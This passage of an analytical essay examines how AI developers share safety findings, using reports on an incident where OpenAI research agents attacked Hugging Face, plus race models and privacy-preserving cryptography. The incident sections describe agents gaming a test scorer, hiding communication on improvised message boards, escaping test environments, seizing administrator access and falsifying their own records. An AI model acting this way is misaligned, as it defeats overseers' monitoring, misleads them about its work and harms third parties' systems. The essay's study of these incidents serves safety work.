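Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning traces and concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the agents could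 have passed just by submitting the flags.

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter companion post, gives the same explanation but adds that many agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. The difference matters to other developers because a company that blamed the attack on answer theft might lock up the answers, which would not have stopped agents that already had them. It would also need to protect the scorer and find out what its agents believe about how they are scored.

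### What the two reports left out

| Item | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report | Reason for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and scale | Generalized: an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol" | Generalized: a label, with some context about the model's use withheld | Intellectual property |
| Training method | Generalized: training for persistence and teamwork, with examples of cheating that earned reward | Some context withheld | Intellectual property |
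| Evaluation set-up | Mostly stated, but not the exact prompt or how long agents could work | Instructions summarized, working budgets withheld | Intellectual property for the budgets, none for the prompt |
| Transcripts | Withheld, though the companion post has short excerpts | Up to thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, others paraphrased | Intellectual property |
| Cause | Generalized: patterns in training, with charts of how they changed | Motive stated in detail, origin in training not covered | None |
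| Remedy | Stated for monitoring and response, generalized for training | Not covered | None |

The reasons come almost entirely from the METR and Redwood report, which marks many of its redactions. OpenAI's report doesn't mark what it leaves out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed that the prompt was missing and asked OpenAI about it, but OpenAI did not respond. She also found OpenAI's 37-page report much less technical than Hugging Face's shorter account, which included code and evidence from its systems. Hugging Face had no unreleased model to protect, though it did have security details to consider.

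Some redactions in the other report are surprisingly small. One agent that organized much of the work appears as "PHASEONE[big]" because OpenAI removed the second half of its name. The agent had apparently named itself after its working budget, the amount of reasoning it could still do, and OpenAI treated budgets as secret. An editor searching only for figures labeled as budgets would have missed the one in this name.

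The limit on reasoning excerpts is harder to explain. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. Preventing distillation can't be the whole reason, because distillation needs far more text than the excerpts contained. The excerpts might reveal something about how the model had learned to reason, but OpenAI cited only intellectual property.

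The limit did keep some evidence from readers. One agent had considered whether falsifying its records would fool the scorer. Its reasoning was not among the thirty excerpts, and the investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so they left it out.

OpenAI disclosed more about its organizational remedies than about its training remedies. It now monitors reasoning traces during training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A rival could copy these rules the same day. For training, OpenAI listed aims, such as reducing behavior that exploits weaknesses in rewards, but didn't explain how it would achieve them.

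### What the investigators could see

METR had asked for this kind of investigation in late July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers examine the most serious ones, to find out what motives drove the agents and how training had produced those motives. OpenAI let the investigators study the motives, but the agreed scope excluded training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, and whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern. The training question was the most likely to involve capability secrets. OpenAI answered it alone, and the investigators did not see its report before publication.

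Within those limits, the outside researchers had unusually good access. Two from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. They received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, which OpenAI attested were unredacted. Anthropic had no such access to reasoning when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025.

Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had also made unavailable to its own researchers. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and it sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably. The team noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

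The investigators found a good way to check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. The first 285 or so transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, contained few of these agents. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that it had supplied only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they already had. This time it selected them by a simple rule that covered any agent using the board in that period.

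This time they identified the likely author of 99 messages out of 100. If the transcripts had contained the authors of only 95% of all messages, the chance of such a good result would have been

$$0.95^{100} + 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{99} \approx 0.04$$

so the true share was probably higher. During the same visit, the investigators learned that some agents had managed to falsify records of their own actions. At least 96 transcripts contained small tests of this.

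Other reviewers could use this method whenever a company supplies two sets of records that refer to each other. It would fail if the company had removed the same events from both.

### OpenAI's control over the text

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It commented on several drafts between August 2 and August 24, addressing structure, emphasis and tone as well as secrets. Wijk and colleagues stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that a desire not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of their decisions about the text.

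To help readers judge the redactions, they state on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This assurance is useful but limited, because a detail could be unimportant to a conclusion about the agents' motives and still be what another company needs to prevent an attack.

The statement also can't replace evidence readers would want to check. For example, the investigators estimated that technical resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity on the board. One calculation had given 7.5%, which they considered too high, but OpenAI redacted their reasons. The difference hardly affects their account of the attack, but readers have to take the lower figure on trust.

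### What other developers could do with the reports

Much of the useful content requires no knowledge of OpenAI's model. A safety team could make at least four checks:

- **Look for impossible tasks.** No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Any company can list the tasks that none of its models has solved, then fix them, remove them or let an agent report that it is stuck.
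- **Look for hidden communication.** A company can search its shared services for messages between agents that it meant to keep apart.
- **Monitor tests as well as products.** OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.
- **Test the usual safeguards.** In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software from an OpenAI product cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

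The figures for impossible tasks are particularly informative. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

$$\frac{0.93 / 198}{0.07 / 700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the board. Some of these tasks may have been merely very hard, but a company can act on the pattern without knowing which.

OpenAI also disclosed failures unrelated to its technology. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that the company missed or failed to act on several signals. The team that saw the agents' messages in May knew something that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand. Another company can ask whether its own training staff would know whom to tell about such messages, and the answer would reveal nothing to a rival. Such admissions are embarrassing, and OpenAI might have been less willing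 to make them if the attack had stayed inside its own network.

The omission of the reasoning budgets is a greater loss. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer, and said that some had budgets "far beyond" those in its products. A safety team would want to know roughly at what budget the danger begins, and OpenAI could have shared this as a rounded multiple of the customer limit.

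The clearest example of a recipient acting on what OpenAI shared is JFrog, a company outside the AI industry. OpenAI privately reported flaws in the internal service to JFrog, which makes the software, and helped it test the repairs. Like the flaw that exposed the width of OpenAI's models, these flaws could be fixed without knowing anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

Other AI developers have reason to think the findings apply to them. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. According to METR, Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and METR's own *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. That report shows that such behavior is common, while the Hugging Face investigation is detailed enough to show how it can develop over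 several days.

Both reports appeared too early to show whether Anthropic, Google or Meta changed their tests in response. Any of these companies could easily show that it had, for instance by publishing the number of impossible tasks it removed.

### What rivals learned about OpenAI's models

Rivals knew the most important fact, that OpenAI had agents able to break into a real company, more than a month before the reports came out. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had described an autonomous system that took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. OpenAI then attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" model it had not released. Anyone could infer the capability from these statements, so later redactions could not keep it secret.

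The August reports added some less obvious clues. The research model was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but comparable in scale, which suggests that the improvement came from better training rather than a larger model. This is uncertain because OpenAI did not define "scale". OpenAI also named two of the aims of that training, persistence and collaboration between agents. Together, these details would help a competitor decide whether to spend its money on a bigger model or on more reinforcement learning.

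OpenAI's explanation of the message board is also useful for both safety and capabilities. OpenAI believes the agents improvised ways to communicate because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool. Other developers can learn from this that teaching agents to collaborate can lead them to do so where nobody wants it. But OpenAI could not have given that warning without also revealing to rivals that the skill carries over to new settings, which is encouraging for anyone building such agents.

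The agents' budgets were redacted, but a rival can still tell that OpenAI was testing on a very large scale. Wijk and colleagues wrote that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were 5 million, the 1,300 transcripts would contain 6.5 billion tokens, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all. A rival can't work out the budget of any one agent from these figures.

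From the technical report, rivals could also infer that OpenAI's Astra family of models was already good at hacking by mid-July, weeks before OpenAI released Astra. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had said Astra was not involved. The technical report adds that on July 19 a different model from the same family gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems during a test.

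These clues may not stay valuable for long. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If OpenAI is right, rivals will learn most of this from their own models, and they will need the warnings before then.

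## Nuclear weapon locks and the fear of helping a laggard

A company may hesitate to share a safety finding because doing so could help a *laggard*, a developer with less capable models, catch up. But the company also benefits if the laggard's models are safe, since a disaster at one developer could harm all of them. The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, and it told the Soviet Union about a device that prevents people from using nuclear weapons without permission.

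### What the United States told the Soviet Union

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States wanted these locks partly because it kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries. At one airfield in Germany, inspectors found a German pilot in the cockpit of a plane loaded with nuclear weapons and ready for takeoff. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot if the pilot tried to leave without authorization. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) sets out the crash program of Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, to fit PALs to the weapons in Europe.

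The United States had good reason to want the Soviet Union to have such locks too. An unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, and a lock would not make a Soviet warhead more powerful. Bucknall and colleagues say the Americans shared basic designs, while the political scientist Jeffrey Ding says they shared only the general concept. In either case, the Americans withheld sensitive information about the weapons themselves, which Soviet engineers did not need in order to design a lock.

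This was possible because the early locks were simple. The first was a three-digit combination lock, and some versions blocked the space where someone had to insert a part before the weapon could fire. An engineer could explain these locks without saying anything about the explosives or the nuclear core.

Later PALs would have been much harder to explain safely. Designers realized that a thief could wire around a lock outside the circuitry, so they buried the lock deep inside the weapon. They also made some weapons disable themselves permanently if anyone tried to bypass the lock or entered too many wrong codes. To teach a rival to do this, an American designer would probably have had to explain which parts a weapon can't fire without and how they fit together.

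The details of how PALs work seem to have stayed secret, at least from the public. The Soviet Union later had locks of its own, but it is less clear whether it acted on what it learned, because its engineers might have built them anyway. Even the United States was slow to install the locks. In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, the US defense secretary learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs, and it took two more years to finish installing them. A leader that shares a safety method therefore can't assume that the recipient will use it soon.

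### Why complex safety systems are harder to share

Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) examines why countries share some nuclear safety technologies with rivals and not others, and attributes much of the difference to how complex the technology is. If a device is simple, the general idea is enough for the rival's engineers to work out a version for their own weapons. A complex system also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working alongside someone who has it. To transfer that skill, experts from both countries have to spend a lot of time together, which requires trust, and someone could reveal a secret at any meeting.

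Some AI safety methods, such as inoculation prompting, are as simple as the early locks. A system that monitors thousands of agents is more like a late PAL. It has to distinguish real attacks from false alarms, and its staff learn from experience which alarms to take seriously. Another company could read a description of it and still have trouble building one that works. Engineers who could help would have to see how that company's models behave and how it trains them, which is the information it most wants to protect.

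The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. The United States and the Soviet Union already had large arsenals, so explaining a lock did not affect who would get the bomb first, whereas AI companies are still competing to build more capable systems. A lock can also stay in a weapon for years, but AI developers often train new models, and a fix that works on one may fail on the next.

The most important difference is that an AI safety method can become part of what makes the model useful, as RLHF did. But PALs also affected what the military could do. American military leaders resisted the locks at first, then came to accept them because the locks let them spread their weapons out in a crisis without losing control of them, which would previously have been too dangerous. Researchers who model technology races worry that AI safety methods could likewise lead developers to do things they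 would otherwise consider too dangerous.

### A model of a race between AI developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The model works as follows:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a level of capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
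3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
5. A team gets 1 point for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. The number *e* is the teams' *enmity*. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. They compared three situations. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second strongest:

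$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e} \quad \text{(or 1, if } \Delta \ge e\text{)}$$

With maximum enmity and a lead of only 0.1, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would find it worthwhile to cut precautions and overtake it. With a lead of 1 or more, the winner can choose complete safety without being overtaken.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses

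$$s = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

so weak teams take the most risk. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, they all choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*). In both cases *s* again cannot exceed 1. The table gives the chance of disaster these rules imply for a few values.

| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
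| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A higher *µ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners. In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Learning about rivals as well usually increases the danger further, but in the last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, it makes teams safer than knowing only their own capabilities.

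This result is about knowledge of capabilities, and the theoretical model includes no safety findings for teams to share, but the result still matters for how a company edits a report. When OpenAI revealed roughly how capable the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was, it gave rivals the kind of information that can intensify a race in the theoretical model. Removing such information could therefore reduce risk as well as protect OpenAI's business. However, if rivals learned from it that they were far behind, they might stop cutting corners.

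### How much depends on the assumptions

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real research involves luck, so a slightly weaker team may win. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager therefore let the weaker competitor win some of the time in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). They call a race more "decisive" when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races. Competitors who discover that they are nearly level still cut corners, but those who discover a large gap compete less. The second effect is stronger in a less decisive race.

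Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a leader in their model can make a careless laggard harmless just by beating it. That assumption seems wrong for AI, since a company with the second-best model can release it too. Emery-Xu and his coauthors found that the danger grows as the losers account for a larger share of it. Weaker competitors take more risks, and everyone is tempted to rely on other people's precautions. A leader that can't make a laggard harmless by winning has a much better reason to help it become safer.

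However, helping the laggard catch up could be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when countries use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing a safety finding that also greatly improves capabilities could remove that restraint.

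A leader that fears helping a laggard can ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyze a deal in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use it for weapons. Such a deal can hold without anyone to enforce it, because each side loses something if it cheats. But when the rewards of being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. Between companies, an agreement to stay out of a technology could also break antitrust law.

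### When safety knowledge leads to more risk

A safety finding may also make a competitor move faster, even if it contains no capability secrets. People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, which is called *risk compensation*. For instance, drivers who wear seatbelts may drive a little faster. The added risk usually cancels only part of the safety benefit.

Competition can make the effect much larger. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model, developed with Trager and others, in which each company chooses between safety and performance. Suppose a company is willing to release an AI system with a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a new safety method lowers this to 3%. The company could keep the risk at 3%, or it could give the system more freedom to act or skip some tests until the risk is back at 5% and the product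 is better than its rivals'. If every company does the latter, they all have more powerful systems and the same total risk as before.

In this model, safety knowledge always reduces risk when companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach. They can't use the extra safety to raise performance, because that would cost too much. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be in this position. A moderately careful company has been holding back, so it has more room to raise performance after a small safety improvement, and only a large improvement is certain to make it safer.

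In this model, a reckless laggard may therefore be a better recipient of a safety finding than a careful one, even though a leader might expect the careful one to make better use of it. This conclusion is weaker if the finding also improves performance, because then even the reckless company can go faster. Modeling Cooperation also found that a safety improvement can increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that it considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

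All these models are theoretical, and none measures how real AI companies respond to a safety finding. They are most useful for identifying what a company would need to estimate before deciding to share.

### A break-even calculation

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate that decision. A leader is four months, or about 17 weeks, ahead of a laggard and has found a way to prevent reward hacking that also makes training more efficient. If the leader shares the method, the laggard will finish its next model two weeks sooner, and the chance that this model causes a disaster will fall from 10% to 8%.

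The leader had planned to use its 17 weeks for safety tests. Each week of tests lowers the chance of a disaster from its own model by 0.4 percentage points. To stay four months ahead after sharing, it would have to release two weeks earlier, and losing two weeks of tests would add 0.8 points of risk. The laggard's risk would fall by 2 points, so total risk would fall by about 1.2 points.

More generally, the change in total risk is approximately

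$$\Delta R = f\,t\,r - (1-k)\,\Delta p$$

where *t* is the number of weeks the laggard saves, *r* is the value of one week of the leader's tests, and *f* is the share of the lost weeks that the leader takes out of its testing. Δ*p* is the fall in the laggard's risk, and *k* is the share of it that the laggard gives up by taking more risks. Sharing makes the world safer if Δ*R* is negative. Here *f* is 1 and *k* is 0, so the leader breaks even if the method lowers the laggard's risk by 0.8 points. Below that, sharing does more harm than good.

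| Assumption changed | Leader's risk (points) | Laggard's risk (points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| The laggard saves five weeks | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| The laggard saves eight weeks | +3.2 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| The laggard gives up half its safety gain to go faster | +0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| The laggard had a 75% chance of finding the method itself before release | +0.8 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
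| The leader is only one month ahead, so each week of tests is worth 1.2 points | +2.4 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| The leader keeps all its tests and accepts a shorter lead | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The time saved matters as much as the safety gained, so the leader has good reason to sanitize the finding. If it could describe how to prevent the cheating without revealing the part that speeds up training, the laggard might save only a few days. The fifth row shows that the leader should also consider whether the laggard is about to make the discovery itself. If so, sharing adds little safety but may still save the laggard some work.

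The last row gives the largest reduction in risk, but the leader loses two weeks of its lead. After eight such disclosures it would be only about a week ahead, so it can't treat each decision separately. To judge whether one disclosure is in its own interest, the leader has to estimate how much a week of lead is worth in dollars. Suppose a disaster at the laggard would cost the leader $50 billion in lost business. Reducing the risk of that disaster by 2 percentage points is then worth $1 billion to the leader, and it should share if a week of lead is worth less than $500 million.

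People disagree strongly about what a lead is worth. Some expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task, to gain enough power to dominate all the others. If they are right, a leader would rarely give up even a week near the end of the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, represent this view with the following payoffs for two countries, in arbitrary units:

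| | B does not race | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not race** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In their view, racing makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its AI, or that a frightened rival starts a war to stop the leader. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, the losers would have time to catch up, and coming second would be much less bad. They concede that racing might make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country can influence its opponent's choice.

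If this argument is right, a one-week lead is worth less and a leader should share more. But the argument is about countries, and a company can lose a great deal of money by coming second even if nobody comes to dominate the world.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a test of secrecy

Withholding a finding protects a lead only if the laggard can't easily catch up without it. OpenAI's o1 is a useful test because OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid the model's reasoning traces. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same type, just over four months later, on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the full version of o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students.

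The method was fairly simple. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and for mathematics a program checked whether the final result was correct. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that problem more likely. DeepSeek first tried this on a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with some worked examples and added further training stages to make the text more readable and the model more helpful.

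OpenAI had kept the details secret but not the general idea. When it announced o1, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with more of this training and more time to think. A well-prepared rival therefore knew what to try and that it would work, which is the hazard Bostrom described.

In early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI saw o1, DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. It may have been heading for the same result anyway, in which case R1 is weaker evidence of how quickly a secret method spreads. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation to copy its models. If so, DeepSeek got some of its help from OpenAI's products, though it could not have collected o1's full reasoning traces through the ordinary interface.

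### What a four-month lag can show

R1 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading models. The leading companies had become more secretive by then, but that had not kept open models far behind.

The lag puts a rough upper limit on how much secrecy slowed the best open developers. Even if full access to the leader's methods would have let them match each leading model on the day of its release, secrecy would have delayed them by only four months. That delay comes from everything the leader withheld, including its data, code and training methods. Divided equally among 20 secrets, it would be about six days each. Real secrets differ greatly in value, and one as important as RLHF might be worth months. But most safety findings would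 probably save a laggard less than the two weeks in the break-even example.

Secrecy could add much less than four months to the lag. A laggard also needs chips, money and time to train a model, so it would be behind even if the leader published everything. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would have to compare the lag with what it would have been under open publication, which nobody has observed. Comparing methods the leader published with similar ones it kept secret would help, if researchers could find enough pairs.

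A stable lag also doesn't prove that secrets spread quickly. Laggards can learn from published research and from employees who change jobs, make the same discoveries independently, or train on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Each would call for a different response. If distillation explains most of the catching up, for example, a company protects its lead better by controlling access to its model than by removing sentences from a safety report.

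The measurement has two weaknesses. It compares only released models, so it misses any stronger models the leader keeps for internal use. OpenAI had such a model during the Hugging Face attack. The measurement also relies on benchmark scores, which a laggard can match even if its model is worse at work the benchmarks don't cover. In both cases, the leader's real advantage would be larger than four months, and its secrets might be more valuable.

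The capability lag also doesn't measure how far laggards trail in safety. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were not generally better at resisting jailbreaks, so a laggard could match a leader's abilities in four months and take much longer to match its safeguards. Researchers could measure the safety lag by recording when a leading company first prevents a particular failure and when each competitor does the same. If that lag were a year, laggards would spend about eight months with models as capable as the leader's had been, but without protections the leader had already developed.

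## Proposals to compute a shared result without showing the data

To find out how far it trails its rivals in safety, a developer would have to compare its record with theirs, which they are unlikely to share. Cryptographers have developed ways for several parties to compute one agreed result while each keeps its own data private. A company using these methods would decide which question its rivals could get answered, instead of editing a report and hoping it had removed every detail that could let them infer its secrets.

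| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Each developer's count of incidents | The total | Everyone reports a true count |
| Private set intersection | Two firms' lists of attackers | The entries on both lists | Neither firm pads its list with guesses |
| Secure enclave | One party's model and another's test | The test results | The hardware is sound and its operators are honest |
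| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model and a public test | A score, with proof that it is correct | The test is worth passing |

### Secret sharing for pooled totals

Suppose that developers A, B and C had 7, 12 and 3 incidents last year in which an agent escaped its test environment. They want to know the total, but none wants to reveal its own count. They agree to keep only the remainder after dividing by 100, so that 207 counts as 7, and then do the following:

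1. Each developer splits its count into three shares. It picks two of them at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count.
2. It keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the others.
3. Each developer adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the sum.
4. Anyone can add the three announced sums to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum |
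|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's count | 41 | 88 | 78 | 207, or 7 |
| Shares of B's count | 65 | 20 | 27 | 112, or 12 |
| Shares of C's count | 90 | 54 | 59 | 203, or 3 |
| Announced | 96 | 62 | 64 | 222, or 22 |

B receives the number 88 from A but learns nothing about A's count from it, because A was equally likely to send any number from 0 to 99 whatever that count was. B learns only the total of 22, and therefore that A and C had 10 incidents between them.

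If B and C worked together, they could find A's count by subtracting their own counts from the total. With six participants, as in the Frontier Model Forum, five would have to cooperate to find the sixth's count. A smaller group would learn only the combined count of the remaining companies.

The method does not check that the counts are true. A developer that wanted the problem to look rare could enter a lower number, and nobody would notice. The developers would also need to use the same definition of an incident, or the total would mean little.

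Secret sharing adds little overhead when computing totals because each developer can add its shares on its own. Multiplying secret numbers requires the participants to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for every token. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), one of several works on running language models this way, reports that joint computation adds significant overhead, much of it from communication. Secret sharing therefore suits counts and rates much better than running a safety test on a secret model.

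### Adding noise to protect small groups

The method hides nothing when only two developers take part. If A has 7 incidents and B has 12, the total is 19, and A can subtract its own 7 to get B's figure. Totals published over time can also reveal one developer's figure. If three developers report a total of 22 incidents, and the total rises to 31 when a fourth joins and nothing else changes, the fourth had 9.

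*Differential privacy* reduces this risk by adding random noise. It requires that adding or removing one incident hardly changes the chance of any published result. If *D* and *D*′ are two sets of records that differ by one incident, and *M* is the method that produces the published figure, then for every set of possible results *S*

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy. At *ε* = 0.5, one incident changes the chance of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. A developer can achieve this by adding Laplace noise, which is concentrated around zero and has an average size of 1/*ε*, or 2 incidents.

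Suppose B draws a noise value of +2 and enters 14 instead of 12. The total becomes 21, and A calculates a figure of 14 for B. A knows that the noise is smaller than about 6 in 95% of cases, so it can conclude only that B probably had between 8 and 20 incidents. But the noise also makes the total wrong by 2, or about 11%. The percentage error is usually smaller in larger groups. If six companies had 300 incidents in total and each added its own noise, the typical error would be about 7, or 2%.

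This amount of noise hides a single incident but not a company's whole record. B would need noise 28 times as large, with an average size of 56, to make it equally hard to tell whether it had 2 incidents or 30. Two companies therefore can't hide their overall records from each other and still get a useful total. Repeating the count with fresh noise also weakens the protection, because the errors average out.

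### Private set intersection for finding common attackers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information about attempts to distill their models, but sharing records of suspicious accounts can reveal who their customers are. *Private set intersection* would let two firms find the accounts, internet addresses or files that appear on both their lists. Apart from the matches, each firm would learn only how long the other's list is.

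The firms could try to do this by exchanging hashes. A hash is a fixed-length code that a public formula computes from an entry. But there are only about 4.3 billion addresses in the older internet address system, so a firm could hash them all and look up the ones it received. A common solution gives each firm a secret key:

1. Both firms use the same public formula to turn each entry into a number.
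2. Firm A raises each of its numbers to a secret power *a*, divides by a large public prime and sends B the remainders. Firm B does the same with its own secret power *b*.
3. Each firm applies its own power to the numbers it received.
4. The firms compare the results. Because (*x*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*x*ᵇ)ᵃ, an entry on both lists ends up as the same number.

The table shows a toy version in which the prime is 23, *a* is 3 and *b* is 5.

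| Entry | Starting number | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| A's second | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| B's first | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| B's second | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Both firms have an entry that ends up as 6, so they have one attacker in common. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers.

A firm could cheat by adding entries it has no reason to suspect, such as companies it hopes to win as customers, to see which ones its rival has flagged. Limiting the length of the lists would make this harder. The method also finds only exact matches, so it works for account details and files but misses a jailbreak if the attacker has changed one word.

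Two firms that find a match can then discuss that attacker and not their other customers. But a company most needs to hear about attacks it hasn't seen, and those are never in the intersection, so someone still has to warn it about them.

### Secure enclaves for testing a hidden model

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the tester's prompts reached the other company's servers. A *secure enclave* could prevent this. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator could use one:

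1. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. The chip signs a hash of all the software it has loaded. Both parties check that this matches the software they agreed on, a step called *attestation*.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can give the other a fake model or test to practice with.
4. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test, both encrypted.
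5. Each reviews the other's code. A party can hide some of its code if a program confirms that the hidden part uses only approved functions, such as adding tables of numbers, which can't send data out.
6. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever party they agreed on.

OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this purpose, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The outside researcher could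 see the model's whole architecture, which would be unacceptable for most commercial models.

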